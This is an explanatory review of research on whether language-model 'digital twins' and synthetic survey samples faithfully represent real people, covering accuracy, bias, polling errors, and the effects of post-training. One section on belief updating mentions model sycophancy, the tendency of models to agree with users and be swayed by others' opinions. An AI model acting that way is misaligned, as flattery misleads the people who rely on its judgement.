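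*Stereotyping* means relying too heavily on demographic categories. The distance between twins with the full record and twins with only the 14 demographic facts was 0.132, about half the distance between the full-record twins and the real people.

*Representation bias* means that digital twins predict some groups more accurately than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.

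The twins also showed *ideological biases*. For instance, they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts were, and more inclined to believe that people are fair and can be trusted.

The fifth distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins answered factual questions perfectly and did not show the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose an option because it lies between two extremes. They showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a famous experiment, but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had read about the famous experiment. A twin can therefore reproduce a human bias because the bias is well known, so a match there is little evidence that the twin will share the person's biases in other situations.

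### Twins built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) reports much better results. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It used an existing script about people's life stories and views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also took part in five experiments and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

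The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. On the GSS, accuracy means choosing exactly the same answer as the person.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the GSS |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
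| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned twin with the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins built from demographics alone did scarcely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Twins built from both the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. This consistency, called test-retest agreement, is a useful benchmark, but a twin can exceed it. Suppose a doctor gives one answer nine times out of ten and the opposite answer otherwise. Any two of the doctor's answers agree 82% of the time, while a twin that always gives the usual answer agrees with the doctor 90% of the time.

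To make the fine-tuned twins, the researchers trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and those participants' answers to the same questions it would predict. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same training with only demographic information reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on knowing a lot about each person. It also depended on having other people's answers to the question, which don't exist when the question is new.

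Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, including several that Peng and colleagues had reported. For each, they calculated how much of the gap between demographic twins and real people closed when the twins had the interview and survey answers. For example, the spread of the demographic twins' answers was 70% of the human spread, and adding the interview and survey data raised it to 87%, which closed 57% of the gap. The median share closed across the eight distortions was 53.5%, or 69.3% for the fine-tuned twins.

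None of the eight disappeared. The attitudes of the twins with the richer data still correlated too strongly with political ideology, at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.57 for demographic twins and 0.26 for people. In the five experiments, these twins typically overstated effect sizes by a factor of 4.9, down from 8.2.

Twins given the interview and survey answers matched their own person more closely than they matched a generic simulation with no personal data. They agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. For demographic twins, the figures were 61% and 75%. With the interview and survey answers, gaps in accuracy by education and income also shrank until they were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

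The twins clearly failed to predict how people played economic games. In one of these, the dictator game, a player receives money and decides how much of it to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the richer data were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins, 0.28 for predicting the average choice, and 0.21 for people repeating the games. The extra data did not reduce hyper-rationality either. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned twins predicted the same choice for nearly everyone and had become too generous instead of too calculating.

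The startup Simile grew out of this research. Three of the researchers co-founded it and a fourth owns shares. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. Park and colleagues collected their data before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards. They registered their core analyses in advance, but not the combined twins, the fine-tuning or the distortion measures. Other researchers can check much of the work, because the code is public and academics can apply for the survey answers, though not for the interviews.

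### Why the two studies disagree

A better model probably explains only a small part of the difference. Peng and colleagues saw no improvement from newer models. In Park and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B without fine-tuning scored 69.0% with the rich data, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.4% with demographics alone.

The difference in questions is a more likely explanation. The GSS has surveyed Americans about politics, religion and family for decades, so its results are probably common in the text that models learn from. A model may be able to predict which attitudes go together before it receives any information about the person. Many of Peng and colleagues' studies used new material, which has no such background.

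The GSS twins also had more relevant records. When a twin had survey answers, the researchers removed the question it had to answer but left most of the others. If a twin was asked how much confidence someone has in one institution, its records might include that person's confidence in several others. The researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but they found that the interviews still directly revealed the answers to about one question in ten and provided a basis for inferring about four in ten more.

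This is fine, since a twin is supposed to use all the information it has, but it means the high scores are mostly evidence about questions close to ones the person has already discussed. The economic games support this reading. The same people, model and interviews produced no improvement when predicting what people would do with real money rather than what they would say in a survey. A doctor who tells an interviewer that patients should always decide for themselves may still push a patient towards a decision when the ward is busy.

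The two groups also report different statistics. Peng and colleagues point out that the original version of Park's study reported a much higher correlation than they did, but computed it across questions for each person. The revised version still does something similar for personality, comparing the pattern of each person's five trait scores with the twin's. Demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 on this measure, even though their average error was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the sample's average scores. Using the interview and survey answers raised the correlation to 0.86 and reduced the error by more than a quarter, so those twins captured something specific to the individual.

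Two European studies give further evidence on how much the choice of questions matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They set aside 183 questions at random and gave the models up to 766 of each person's other answers from the same survey. Although they used small open models, the best between-person correlation was 0.590, three times that of Peng and colleagues. The best accuracy was 0.788, compared with about 0.65 for a model with no personal data. The answers from one model's twins varied about as much as people's, so the twins' answers were not always too uniform.

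This shows that a weak correlation isn't inevitable. But about two-thirds of the questions set aside concerned migration, housing, work or income, and only 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. It is easier to infer that someone with a mortgage owns a home than to predict how they would judge a difficult case.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, set a harder task with a Dutch panel. In one test, they gave models people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023, then had the models predict the same people's 2023 answers to a different set of regular questionnaires. GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right answer 47.8% of the time with no personal data, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with the most relevant earlier answers added. Some people will have changed their minds between surveys, and the study has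 no test-retest figure to show how many. Still, the small gain suggests that a person's earlier answers are much less useful for predicting answers to questions unlike those the person has already been asked.

The twins in this study were better at matching the overall spread of answers, a task that belongs with simulated opinion polls. They were poor at reproducing which people resemble one another. When the researchers grouped the people, and then the twins, by their answers, the two groupings matched barely better than chance in almost every version.

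### The person or the average person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, asked how much of a twin's accuracy comes from information about the person. They compared twins from four public datasets with a rule that predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers. The rule was more accurate on all four datasets. On Peng and colleagues' data, for example, it scored 76.9 out of 100, and the twins scored 75.8.

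This also explains the encouraging early result from Toubia and colleagues. When Ahn and colleagues recalculated it, the twins reached 89.0% of people's test-retest accuracy, but the simple rule reached 92.6%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because the simple rule needs other people's answers to the same question and the twins don't. The rule can't be used on a question that nobody has answered yet. But the comparison shows that a high accuracy score, even one close to people's own consistency, is no evidence that a twin represents a particular person.

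To measure what the twins miss, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view of this question + noise

Suppose doctors rate how much they would worry about various pregnancies. One doctor may have a general tendency to worry more than colleagues about nearly everything, but also a particular view that makes them unusually relaxed about home births. Any change in the doctor's rating when they answer the same question again is noise.

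Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to separate these parts because its participants answered some questions twice. Of the variation around the average answers, 6.4% came from general tendencies, 54.8% from particular views, and 38.8% from noise. A perfect twin could therefore account for 61.2% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.78. The actual twins accounted for 5.3%, a correlation of about 0.23. They captured about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their particular views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the particular views, so much of what the twins missed was stable and predictable.

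The twins did contain some information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in Peng and colleagues' data with another participant's twin, the share of variation the twins accounted for fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

The twins captured much more about some subjects than others. For ten questions about support for public policies, their predictions of particular views accounted for 13.4% of the variation. For 29 questions on other subjects, they accounted for 0.4%, although people's views on those subjects were almost as stable. Either the records contained little about those subjects or the model failed to use what they contained, or both. A standard statistical method given the same records and other participants' answers accounted for 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the twins but far below the 61.2% limit.

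On Peng and colleagues' data, fine-tuned twins captured less than half as much of people's particular views as the twins had before fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues. Fine-tuning also raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. That looks like progress against insufficient individuation, but the added variation didn't bring each twin's answers closer to those of the person it simulated.

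The results probably differ because Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on one set of questions and tested on another, whereas Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within a collection of 210 social science experiments. A fine-tuned model accounted for 7.6% of the variation in the experiments it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new ones, less than a model without fine-tuning. A developer who needs a twin to answer unfamiliar questions can't count on a fine-tuning gain measured on familiar ones.

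Other tests find that twins match the average much better than the individual. In a framing experiment, people see the same choice described as a gain or as a loss, and the wording changes what they choose. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins closely reproduced the size of this effect, but the correlation between individual twins and the people they simulated was near zero.

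Zhang and Ma repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six newer or different models. Accuracy was again around 70%. Between-person correlations were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers. Correlations across questions were much higher.

Zhang and Ma's twins were also hyper-rational in tasks that don't test factual knowledge. In one task, people repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will occur when one is more likely. The best strategy is to pick the likelier outcome every time. Only 30% of people did so, but all the models did. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even though it prevents a larger one. Refusals ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% among the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures.

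DeepSeek V4-Flash is an exception to this pattern. It reproduced 11 of the 16 biases in the dataset, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. But a model that reproduces a bias on average may still assign it to the wrong individuals.

A twin may also give plausible answers for reasons that don't match the person's. Zhang and Ma examined how the items of a personality questionnaire relate to one another. Among people, some items indicate a trait more strongly than others. In the fullest test, more than half of the items differed significantly in strength between twins and people, even when the twins had rich personal records. A twin and a person could therefore get the same openness score from different combinations of answers.

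### People far from the average

Twins do worst for unusual people, as we would expect if they lean towards the average. Zhang and Ma found that on every task, twins scored too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high scores. Jia and colleagues found that twins were most accurate for people with common patterns of answers and least accurate for people with rare ones.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models did best for people with middling scores. For people with very high or very low scores, they often gave answers that scored near the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

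A twin that drifts towards the average person would lose some of the unusual care or honesty that led designers to choose a trusted human. Its average accuracy could still look good, because most questions don't depend on those qualities.

The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and social media posts are a much poorer source than a two-hour interview. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4's answers fitted the scores fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. At least for those traits, GPT-4 could play an unusual person when told exactly how the person was unusual, but it could not reliably infer this from the person's posts.

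## Simulated survey samples compared with real surveys

Some users of simulated people want to know about a population rather than any particular person. A polling firm, for example, wants to know what share of voters approve of the president, and a synthetic sample (a set of simulated respondents meant to stand for a population) only has to get that share right. Researchers test such a sample by comparing its totals with those of a real survey that asked the same questions.

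A simulated survey can get the totals exactly right even if it gets every person wrong. Suppose a pollster asks two doctors whether to induce labour a week early. One would wait and the other would induce, but the simulation of each doctor gives the other's answer. The real and simulated surveys would both show an even split.

A wrong total is more informative than a correct one. If each simulated respondent stands for one real person, and the share answering yes is off by 12 points, then at least 12% of the simulated respondents gave the wrong answer. Comparing totals can therefore show that a simulation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

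Errors also cancel in real tests. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments by the American survey company Verasight. In the first, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents and answered as each of them. Its estimate of overall approval of President Trump was off by only about four points, even though it recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved as approving. If 55% of the sample disapproved, that mistake alone would raise approval by 11 points, so other mistakes must have lowered it by at least seven.

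### Pew's test and the differences between groups

On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-profit American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which compared synthetic surveys made up of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. Smith and colleagues concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to a chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

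Exaggerated differences between groups and near-unanimous answers within them could both arise because a model gives every double the most likely answer for its group. Suppose 60% of older doctors and 40% of younger ones would wait before inducing labour. Such a model would have all the older doubles wait and all the younger ones induce, turning a 20-point difference into a 100-point one. If the groups are the same size, the simulated share who would wait is still correct, at 50%. If 70% of the doctors are older, the simulated share is 70%, but the real share is 54%.

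Pew's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a model that has learned crude stereotypes could produce the same pattern. Either way, a doctor who disagrees with most doctors of the same age would get a double that holds the majority view.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health to crime. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in people's own experiences, such as whether they had access to a service. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

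Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, much as Ahn and colleagues found for individual twins. This makes the models a poor guide to how groups differ. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

### Verasight's strongest attempt

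Verasight's first three experiments went badly. The third had an average error of 14.5 percentage points across 52 questions, most of them not about politics. For the fourth, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best synthetic poll they could.

The researchers started with 1,000 records of adult citizens from a large US census survey, which supplied details such as age, education and location. These records don't include political views, so the researchers used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each simulated person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. They then gave each profile to GPT-5.4 and asked how likely that person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. Finally, they weighted the results to match the population, as pollsters do with real surveys.

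| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack on the US Capitol | 5.4 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Voting for a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The average difference across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from their real interviews and measured how far each sample's results were from those of the full set. The synthetic poll did nearly as well as a real poll of that size on voting for Congress and approval of the president. Pollsters ask those questions constantly, so they are also where a synthetic poll is least needed.

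Party, ideology and past vote together account for over 95% of the variation in people's answers to those two questions, so a model given these facts needs little else to predict the answers. Answers are much harder to predict when they depend on recent news or on a subject people have barely considered. The strikes in Venezuela also happened after GPT-5.4's training, so it had no information about how much attention they received.

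The comparison slightly favored the simulation, because the researchers used the same pool of interviews to assign political views and calculate the correct answers. Even so, the errors within parties were much larger than those in the totals, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats leaned too little to the left and the simulated Republicans too little to the right.

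This is the opposite of the exaggeration that Pew found, and the method may explain some of the difference. A model that reports probabilities can spread them over several answers instead of always giving the most likely one. The profiles may also have contributed, because the researchers predicted party, ideology and vote with separate statistical models, each based on demographics and location. A simulated Republican could therefore end up with liberal views more often than a real one would. The errors partly cancelled when the researchers added the parties together.

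Asking GPT-5.4 to reason through each profile before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving it a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because the simulated people's answers all moved towards the national picture in the briefing. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model made almost no difference, which suggests that models from different companies share some biases.

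### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Pollsters can usually make a survey more accurate by interviewing more people. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

As with errors in simulated synapses, larger numbers average out chance errors but not a shared bias. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, the typical error in percentage points is

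√(b² + 2500/n)

where n is the number of respondents and b is the shared bias. With no bias, going from 500 to 5,000 respondents reduces the typical error from 2.2 points to 0.7. With a bias of 6.6 points, the same increase reduces it only from 7.0 to 6.6, and no number of respondents can bring it below 6.6. (Verasight's improvement was smaller still, probably because each simulated person gave probabilities instead of a single answer, which removes some of the chance variation from the start.)

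A large synthetic sample can therefore look far more precise than it is. The usual margin of error for 5,000 respondents is about 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the error Verasight found.

### Predicting an election

A model can do well on old polls because the results were in its training data. To rule this out, Verasight simulated voters in 14 US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections, using GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model, and 1,000 simulated people per state. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these forecasts with preliminary results and with polling averages from the same day.

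On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the synthetic forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. The forecasts picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10. Both favoured Republicans too much, the forecasts by an average of 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. Removing these average biases would reduce the errors to about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so much of the gap came from a bias that all the synthetic forecasts shared. Verasight may have contributed to this bias by calibrating its simulated population partly to the 2024 election, a better year for Republicans.

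Fourteen races on one day are a small test, since a national swing affects all of them. The differences between groups provide further evidence. The simulated voters generally got their direction right but made them too small, as in the earlier poll. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are harder to infer from a party label.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

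A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a simulation of a doctor always recommends waiting, it is perfectly reliable, but it is wrong whenever the real doctor would induce labour.

Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested both properties by repeating a survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen, and surveyed three samples of real people. In total, they had 11,648 observations of 123 variables. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on a German research centre's blog, gives the share of consistency checks that each kind of sample passed from one week to the next:

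| How the researchers obtained the respondents | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Simulated in one batch from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulated one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulated from a varied set of personas, then expanded | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best synthetic samples were almost exactly as consistent as the human ones. But average agreement between synthetic and human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every version, and the methods that greatly improved consistency improved agreement much less. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, but opinions of particular products and the relationships between answers were less stable.

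Developers can easily make a simulation more reliable without making it more faithful. Turning off a model's randomness, for example, produces much the same answers every time. A company that runs a synthetic survey twice and gets the same result has therefore learned very little about its customers. Changing the order of the facts in the prompt can still shift the totals.

Researchers instead use human consistency as a benchmark for accuracy. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by this benchmark measures validity, not the simulation's own reliability. The meaning of the result depends on which answers the researchers compared.

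### Ranking products

One of the most favourable results comes from market research. Researchers at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive simulated 57 surveys about personal care products, which 9,300 people had answered. Language models tend to give unrealistic ratings when asked directly for a number, so the researchers had the model write a sentence about whether it would buy the product. They then converted the sentence into a rating by comparing it with a set of reference sentences. Their method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability.

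A score of 90% means that the simulation distinguished popular products from unpopular ones almost as well as another group of people would, not that 90% of the simulated customers gave the right answer. The researchers calculated each product's average rating among simulated customers and among humans, then measured the correlation between the two sets of averages. They compared this correlation with the one between two random halves of the human respondents.

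As with individual twins, the correlation can be perfect even if every rating is too high, so the simulation might overstate demand for every product. The score also doesn't measure whether any simulated customer resembles a real one.

The simulation is faithful enough if the company only wants to know which toothpaste to develop. It would not be good enough to forecast sales, let alone to predict what one trusted person would decide.

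### Who runs the tests

Most of the organisations that publish these comparisons have an interest in the result. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if synthetic samples worked well. Pew doesn't sell surveys, but its reputation rests on interviewing people. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) presents Pew's refusal to model synthetic opinion as part of a commitment to "people-centered" research. By contrast, Colgate-Palmolive could save money by replacing some of its surveys with synthetic samples, and PyMC Labs could sell the method to other clients.

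Companies that sell synthetic respondents have the most obvious interest in favorable results. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises an average error of 3.3 points and says this matches probability panels, whose members are recruited at random from the population. But the company's own comparison gives those panels an error of 1 to 3 points.

An average error also depends heavily on the choice of questions. The synthetic poll's average error was 2.7 points on Verasight's three best questions and 11.3 points on the three worst, and a company could honestly report either figure. Verasight published the wording and error for all 16 questions. It also fixed its Senate forecasts before anyone voted on election day, so it could not have chosen the races or adjusted the model to suit the results.

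## Experiments on what pushes a simulation away from the person

Comparing a simulation with real people shows how large its errors are, but not what causes them. To find a cause, researchers change one thing, such as the model's training or the wording of the prompt, and check whether the simulation's answers move closer to people's. One likely cause is that developers optimise models for something other than matching people, but only some of these experiments test that directly.

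### Training a model to be a good assistant

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on questions from 20 datasets, which covered opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality. The models predicted what share of a group chose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every answer the same share.

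The effect of post-training depended on how much people agreed. It raised the score by up to 40 points where almost everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more varied, and post-training made predictions worse once entropy rose above about 0.8. Entropy measures how evenly people's answers are spread, from 0 if everyone agrees to 1 if every answer is equally popular. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24.

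A model that strongly favours one answer would produce this pattern. Suppose it predicts that 90% of doctors would wait before inducing labour. If the true figure is 95%, the model is off by 5 points, but if the true figure is 55%, it is off by 35. Hu and colleagues estimated that post-training lowered the models' scores by 1.7 points on average by narrowing the spread of their answers, but raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, probably because the models followed the instructions better.

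However, the comparison changed the method of getting predictions as well as the kind of model. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probability each model gave to each answer, but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, which works much better for them. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the choice of method can decide which kind of model does best, so some of the gains may come from the method.

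Binz and colleagues scored base and post-trained models by the probability they gave to each choice made by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The two models in each pair differ only in their training, so the small but consistent loss of accuracy they found is good evidence that post-training causes the distortion. The loss has also grown in newer models. For Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, the average loss from training a model to follow instructions was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

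Overconfidence can explain at most part of the loss. If post-trained models were only overconfident, their most likely answer would still match people's choices at least as often as the base model's. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, so training must also change which answer the models rank highest. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

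The best-tested remedy is further training on human choices, as in the model Centaur. On Hu and colleagues' questions, Centaur scored 8.5, while an ordinary assistant built from the same base model scored 16.6. Both improved on the base model, but the assistant did well where people agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict disagreement. Hu and colleagues suggest the most faithful simulators will need to combine the two approaches.

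### Assuming that people are rational

Digital twins often reason better than the people they represent. A related error is to predict that people will choose the option with the highest payoff. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Ryan Liu and colleagues that found this error in language models, then tests whether post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do in games.

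The researchers compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. After the researchers removed pairs with unusable or very poor predictions, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same text, the base model still did better five times as often as it did worse, so the difference comes from training and not from the prompt's format.

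The result reversed for simpler decisions. The post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs for games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 pairs for choices between two lotteries. The researchers also compared predictions for the one-off games with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models, 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's actual choices, so in these games a shift towards the rational answer could make a model more faithful.

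This changes once the players have a history. In the bargaining game, post-trained models did better than base models in the first round, by 61 pairs to 32, but base models did better from the second round onwards, by 82 to 4. By then, a player may turn down a profitable offer to punish the other player for an earlier offer. A simulation of a doctor that does well on single questions might similarly fail to predict how the doctor treats a colleague who has let them down before.

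These experiments show that post-training causes the loss in longer games. They don't show that post-trained models predict that people in those games will maximise their winnings, because the researchers made the comparison with the equilibrium only for one-off games. Post-training also rewards answers that seem fair and cooperative, and a fair choice is often not the most profitable one.

Instructions didn't close the gap between base and post-trained models. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions of the prompt in two of the games. One told the models to predict what a human would do, and others told them to act as a naive, selfish or emotional person. The base models still did better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Examples of the person's behaviour don't seem to be enough either, since the post-trained models fell behind just when a record of the same person's earlier play in the game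 became available.

More reasoning has mixed effects. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1, but o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with greater reasoning effort. The researchers suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people's quick judgements, but they didn't test this explanation. Reasoning also improved Verasight's synthetic poll.

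### Changing one's mind

A simulated person may also have to respond to new arguments, for example when copies of a trusted human read one another's answers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 391 people in the UK. Participants gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six language models simulated each participant from their starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

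Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average view after reading, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual people, the models were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The simulated views changed more often than people's actual views did, but usually by less, and most models gave too many neutral answers. The models also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and these rankings had almost no relation to those of the people they simulated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

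The researchers then varied what the models knew about each person. When the models had to guess people's starting views from the other information, all six produced an unrealistic spread of starting views and then got the final views wrong too. Removing demographics and personality but keeping the starting view made no consistent difference in the three models tested. Supplying the person's real starting view therefore helps, but it also makes the task easier, because many people don't change their minds at all.

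It is also hard to apply in a long discussion. After the first exchange, the simulation has to start from its own previous answer instead of the person's. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could then build up, which they call simulation drift. Suppose a doctor would remain strongly opposed to a plan through ten rounds of discussion, while the simulated doctor moves a tenth of a point towards neutral each round. By the end, the simulation is a full point away, although each step looked reasonable. The study covered only one step, so it doesn't show how quickly real simulations drift.

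*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also reports that other people's opinions sway models more easily than they sway humans. It connects this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Assistant training might well encourage that tendency, but neither study shows that it does. Pohl and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model, at several stages of post-training and found no general trend in how accurately it simulated people.

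### Simulated users who make an agent's job too easy

Developers often test an AI agent by having a language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps the customers of an airline or a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

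The simulated customers were too clear and too cooperative. A real customer might begin by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while the simulators more often suggested another approach.

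Part of an agent's job is to find out what the customer has left out, so a simulated customer who leaves nothing out makes the test easier. This can change which agent scores best. Suppose agent A solves 80% of problems when the customer gives all the details and 40% when it has to ask for them, while agent B solves 72% and 60%. If half of real customers leave something out, A solves 60% of their problems and B solves 66%. With simulated customers who always give all the details, A scores 80% and B scores 72%, so the developer picks A even though B would solve more of the real customers' problems.

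Simulators can also inflate an agent's ratings. When GPT-5.1 and the human customers judged the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the customers did, by about 55% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task.

The agent and the tasks stayed the same, so replacing people with simulators must have changed the success rate. The experiment doesn't show how much each habit contributed. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) isolated one habit by comparing pairs of simulated drivers using an in-car assistant. The drivers in each pair differed only in whether they volunteered their travel preferences or waited to be asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant satisfied these preferences more often if the driver volunteered them, by 18 to 44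 percentage points depending on which model played the driver. No real drivers took part, so the effect could be larger or smaller with people.

Neither experiment shows why simulated users are so cooperative. Assistant training is a plausible cause because it rewards clear and polite writing, but testing this would require a comparison with base models. Researchers had specially trained four of the 31 simulators to play users or to seem more human, but these four didn't close the gap with real users. The agent did worse with them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

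Prompting a simulator to behave more realistically can make it less like people overall. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but an overall measure of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another. The gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points.

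*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that without special instructions, simulated users matched the style of real ones only 6–8% of the time, but that handwritten instructions led the models to exaggerate. A simulator told to be impatient, for instance, might be furious in every message. The paper instead bases its simulated users on 7,275 behaviour profiles extracted from more than 14,000 real conversations with chatbots.

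A narrow instruction can correct a specific error, such as conversations that run too long. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real users sent an average of 4.3 messages per conversation, while simulators given a description of the situation sent 8.6. A length limit reduced this to 4.5 and also brought the number of words per message closer to the human average. A simulator can still behave wrongly in a conversation of the right length.

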